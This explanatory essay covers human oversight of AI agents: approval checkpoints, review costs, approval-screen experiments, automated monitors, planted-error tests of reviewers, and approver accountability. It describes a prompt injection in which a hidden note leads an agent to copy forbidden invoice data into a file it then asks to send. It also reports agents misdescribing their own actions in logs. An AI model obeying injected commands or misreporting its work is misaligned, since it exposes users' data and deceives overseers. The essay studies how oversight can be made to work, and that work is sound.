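In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He thinks such rules can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and lets the agency and its supplier shift the blame to the person doing the checking.

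The housing-benefit agent shows how this could happen. The council might answer its critics by pointing out that a caseworker approves every decision to stop a family's payments. If she has 400 decisions a day to approve, her approval gives families very little protection, but the council can still use it to argue for keeping the agent.

One reply is that the AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. This helps only if those requirements work, and a company could still answer questions about them by pointing to its human reviewers.

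People's ability to correct a system depends on what they have to assess. A judge has little basis for correcting an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, because nobody can look up the answer. But a clerk can catch many of an agent's mistakes by looking up a fact, such as when a kettle arrived, though the clerk still has to open the record.

Rather than simply removing people, Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. He would let the public review both. This seems right for companies' agents too, except that a private business has no obvious public body to persuade.

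*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the clerk attended a course, but an experiment is needed to find out whether she would notice a reason to press the button. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that she must catch.

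### Which actions should wait for approval?

A checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person approves its next action. IMDA suggests placing checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as making payments. It also suggests them for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own, such as a spending limit.

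Dayos, the company with the IT helpdesk agent, also asked whether a person could realistically review each type of action. If reviewers don't have time, the log will show that they approved actions they never checked.

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, 12 of them irreversible. A clerk who approves all 400 at 15 seconds each spends 100 minutes. If she reviews only the 12 irreversible ones, at five minutes each, she spends 60 minutes. To compare the benefits, assume that 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, that a wrong reversible action costs $50 and that a wrong irreversible one costs $20,000. Assume also that she catches 20% of errors when she spends 15 seconds on each action and 80% when she spends five minutes.

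| | Approve all 400 | Review the 12 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 100 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Expected loss per day from reversible errors, before review | $194 | $194 |
| Expected loss per day from irreversible errors, before review | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Loss prevented per day | 20% of $2,594 = $519 | 80% of $2,400 = $1,920 |

The longer reviews prevent nearly four times as much loss in less time. Under these assumptions, quick approval of everything would be better only if a reversible mistake cost more than about $1,860 on average.

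The comparison leaves out several things. A reversible action can be undone only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The shop can remove a false fraud marking in seconds, but a customer may be locked out of her account for a month before anyone looks. Somebody also has to sort the actions into the two groups, and may get it wrong. And 388 unreviewed actions can do harm together even if each is harmless alone.

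The clerk could use the 40 minutes she saves to examine eight of the other 388 actions, chosen at random. At an error rate of 1%, she would find only one or two errors in a month of 20 working days. Her checks would directly prevent almost no errors, but the shop would learn what kinds of mistake it was missing. Dayos has a similar check every two weeks, when a reviewer goes through a selection of the tickets its agent closed without an engineer.

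Another advantage of checkpoints for unusual behaviour is that errors make up a larger share of the cases a person sees. If 4 of the 400 actions are wrong, an alarm that flags 90% of wrong actions and 5% of correct ones will send the clerk about 23 cases a day. About 15% of them will be real errors, compared with 1% of all actions. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so she should do better on these cases than on the full list. However, the alarm will miss fraudulent requests that look ordinary and mistakes that the agent makes every day.

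### Showing reviewers the consequence

Even five minutes of careful review may not be enough if the harm depends on something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden command in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the user has forbidden sending the invoice rows.

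Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons states the combined effect: the agent built the file from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps that support this sentence. The screen leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

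The details come from software that records what the agent did, because the agent's own description may be wrong. In one experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant had an agent order a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media and divided among four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

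| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 39 seconds |
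| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the full log. They approved 27 fewer harmful requests than reviewers given a short description. Organising the same facts around the consequence cut harmful approvals by another ten, but this second gain is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more.

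The new screen also made no difference when a request's harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files.

These catch rates probably overstate what reviewers would achieve at work, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. Suppose only one request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers still refuse 14% of legitimate requests and 76% of harmful ones, as they did with the new screen. They would turn down about 185 legitimate requests for every harmful one they stopped. Their colleagues would complain, the reviewers would learn to approve more readily, and they would miss more of the harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with fewer harmful requests.

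All the statements on the screen were also correct. If the software behind the screen produced a confident but false summary, reviewers might trust it just as they trust the agent. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and want to find out whether reviewers would catch deliberately wrong summaries.

### How often should an agent ask?

In long tasks, it also matters when a person checks the work. If they check only the finished result, an early mistake can ruin every later step, but checking each step may take longer than doing the task by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time.

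The model is based on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes in an earlier part of the research. They looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. For each stretch of work between two checkpoints, the expected time is therefore roughly

time to check + probability of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the steps).

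A computer program works backwards from the end of the task. For each step, it calculates which later step would make the best next checkpoint, taking into account the time the rest of the task would need.

One of their test tasks was filling an online shopping basket in eight steps. They assumed that the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time and needed 20 seconds to redo one. If there is an error in the first four steps, a single checkpoint after step 4 saves the agent from redoing steps 5 to 8, which would take 80 seconds. The probability of such an error is 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%, so the checkpoint saves about 33 seconds on average and is worth having if the check takes less time than that. If the agent were right 99% of the time at each step, the checkpoint would save only about three seconds.

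Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Checkpoints that the model chose reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time after an early mistake and 2% after one in the middle, but added 4.5% after a late one.

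The agent made a mistake in every task in this comparison, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that usually succeeds. The model also assumes that people notice any error when they check, but participants in the earlier part of the research missed an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. Some agents also described one action and carried out another, such as announcing a click on 4 July in a calendar and then selecting 9 July. A person who read only the description would have confirmed the step.

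More importantly, the model measures time but not harm. Twenty seconds is a fair measure of the loss when an agent puts the wrong item in a basket, but not when it pays the wrong supplier $20,000. Under the model, a more accurate agent gets fewer checks on both. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of loss to the model and making some checkpoints compulsory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Until someone makes these changes, the model is useful for deciding when to check for wasted work, but it should not be used to decide when to check for dangerous actions.

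### Testing reviewers with known errors

A company that wants to know how many errors its reviewers catch can plant some. Airports already do this with security staff, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. A shop could test its clerks in a similar way:

1. Take genuine past requests and change one fact in each so that the right decision is to refuse. For example, replace a recent delivery date with one from 71 days ago.
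2. Write down which record reveals the problem, and confirm that the clerk can open it.
3. Mix these requests into the clerk's ordinary work, and make sure that nothing happens if she approves one.
4. Record her decision and her reason, since she might refuse a faulty request for the wrong reason.
5. Tell her the result soon afterwards.

If the clerks catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 84% (the 95% confidence interval). The shop can conclude that its clerks are doing real checks and that they miss a substantial share of errors, but not that they are better than another team that caught 40 of 60. It would need nearly 300 planted errors to know the rate to within about five percentage points.

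The shop should also count how many legitimate requests the clerks refuse, since refusing everything would catch all 60 errors.

An average catch rate can hide fatigue. Suppose the shop planted 30 of the errors in each half of the shift, and the clerks caught 27 in the first half and 18 in the second. The overall rate is still 75%, but the rate fell from 90% in the first half to 60% in the second. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, and the shop could respond with shorter shifts or fewer approvals. The tests also add to the workload, because 60 requests at five minutes each take five hours.

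The hardest part is making the planted errors realistic. The shop will probably model them on mistakes it has already discovered, which tend to be easy to spot. If the agent's real errors are subtler, the true catch rate is lower than 75%, and the confidence interval does not account for this. A colleague who knows the business could invent harder cases, but some kinds of mistake may not occur to anyone.

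Planting errors also changes the behavior it is meant to measure. If one ordinary request in 1,000 is wrong and the shop adds ten planted errors to every 1,000, the clerk meets about eleven times as many errors as before. This may well keep her more alert, which is a good reason to continue the tests permanently. But a catch rate measured during a month of testing is a poor guide to her catch rate in months without tests.

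Clerks may resent secret tests, particularly if their manager uses the results to discipline them. The shop can reduce this resentment by telling clerks that it runs tests, without saying when, and by using the results mainly to improve the workload, the screen and the training. A clerk who sees something alarming may also assume it is a test, refuse the request and tell nobody, even when the agent really has tried to send customers' bank details to a stranger. Clerks should therefore report every serious problem as if it were real.

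### Approval compared with other safeguards

A catch rate of 75% can be very good or very bad, depending on what else stands between a mistake and the harm.

| Safeguard | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Work as well on the thousandth action as on the first | Cannot tell a right action from a wrong one if both are within the limits |
| Reversible actions | Reduce the harm of mistakes that nobody foresaw | Somebody has to notice the mistake, and some actions cannot be made reversible |
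| Automated monitoring | Can check every action at once | Misses problems it cannot see or recognise, and raises false alarms |
| Human approval | Can take account of context and exceptions | Slow, and attention fades |

Limits on what an agent can do are usually the best place to start because they don't depend on anyone's attention. They also let people make fewer and better decisions. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, according to the company's account, which IMDA reproduces. Before each run, the head of human resources sets which employees' records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer, and the system blocks anything else. It is much easier for one person to think carefully about those limits once a month than about every payment. But a transfer to the wrong employee could still be within the limits.

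A company can also make more actions reversible. If it holds payments to new suppliers for a day before sending them, a clerk who notices a mistake in the afternoon can still stop the payment. The drawback is that honest suppliers wait a day longer.

Hossain and colleagues also tested automated monitoring. The same software that supplied the facts for their approval screen could block an action by itself when it detected a violation or lacked the information to rule one out. Without blocking, two small AI models carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. With blocking, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

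These results look better than those of the human reviewers, but the tasks were different and the monitor had a complete record of what each agent had done. When parts of the record were missing, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. The models also completed far less of their legitimate work, because the monitor blocked everything it was unsure about. When Hossain and colleagues stopped the monitor from comparing actions with the user's restrictions, it detected 38% of the same violations and raised three times as many false alarms.

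Monitoring and approval may work best together. In a separate test, the monitor failed to flag 13 of 120 violations, or 11%. If a clerk then missed 25% of those, with errors unrelated to the monitor's, fewer than 3% of all violations would get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because both are likely to miss the same cases. The monitor did worse on violations that depended on earlier steps, which people also find hard to see. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending reviewers the cases in which the monitor lacks information, and telling them what is missing. Reviewers would then have fewer requests to read, and would handle those that software cannot decide.

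### When is it fair to hold an approver accountable?

A company that names an approver for every action has someone to question, but she may be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. Blaming her for a missed error is fair only if she had a realistic chance to catch it, which depends on her time, information and authority.

It is easiest to check whether a reviewer had enough time. If a proper review takes five minutes, 400 approvals a day would take more than 33 hours. A clerk with that workload cannot review every request properly, and the manager who assigned it should answer for the result. But if she had 12 reviews and a free morning, and approved a $20,000 payment in four seconds, it is reasonable to ask her why.

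Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests when they saw only a short description. A clerk who approves report.csv on that basis has done what most people would do, and the company that chose the approval screen is more to blame than she is. She would be more to blame if the screen had shown her the user's restriction and the file's origin, and she had been trained to understand them.

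A clerk who reviews an agent's actions has authority only if her refusal stops the action and she can refuse without being punished for slowing the work down. IMDA advises companies to deny an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable, so that silence never counts as approval. A clerk who can refuse single payments but cannot suspend the agent should not have to answer for a fault that keeps producing bad payments.

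Article 26 covers much of this by requiring competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, but a court or regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of the necessary support.

Even a clerk with all of these will miss some errors, and planted errors give the company a fair standard for judging her. If trained colleagues catch 90% of a certain kind of error under the same conditions, the company has reason to ask why she missed several in a row. If they catch only 20%, missing one is no evidence of carelessness.

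The same figures show how many errors the clerk's managers have accepted. With 12 irreversible actions a day and an error rate of 1%, the agent proposes about 30 wrong actions in a year of 250 working days. If the clerk catches 75% of them, seven or eight will get past her. Managers who have seen the audit and changed nothing cannot say that those errors were unforeseeable, even though the clerk approved the actions.
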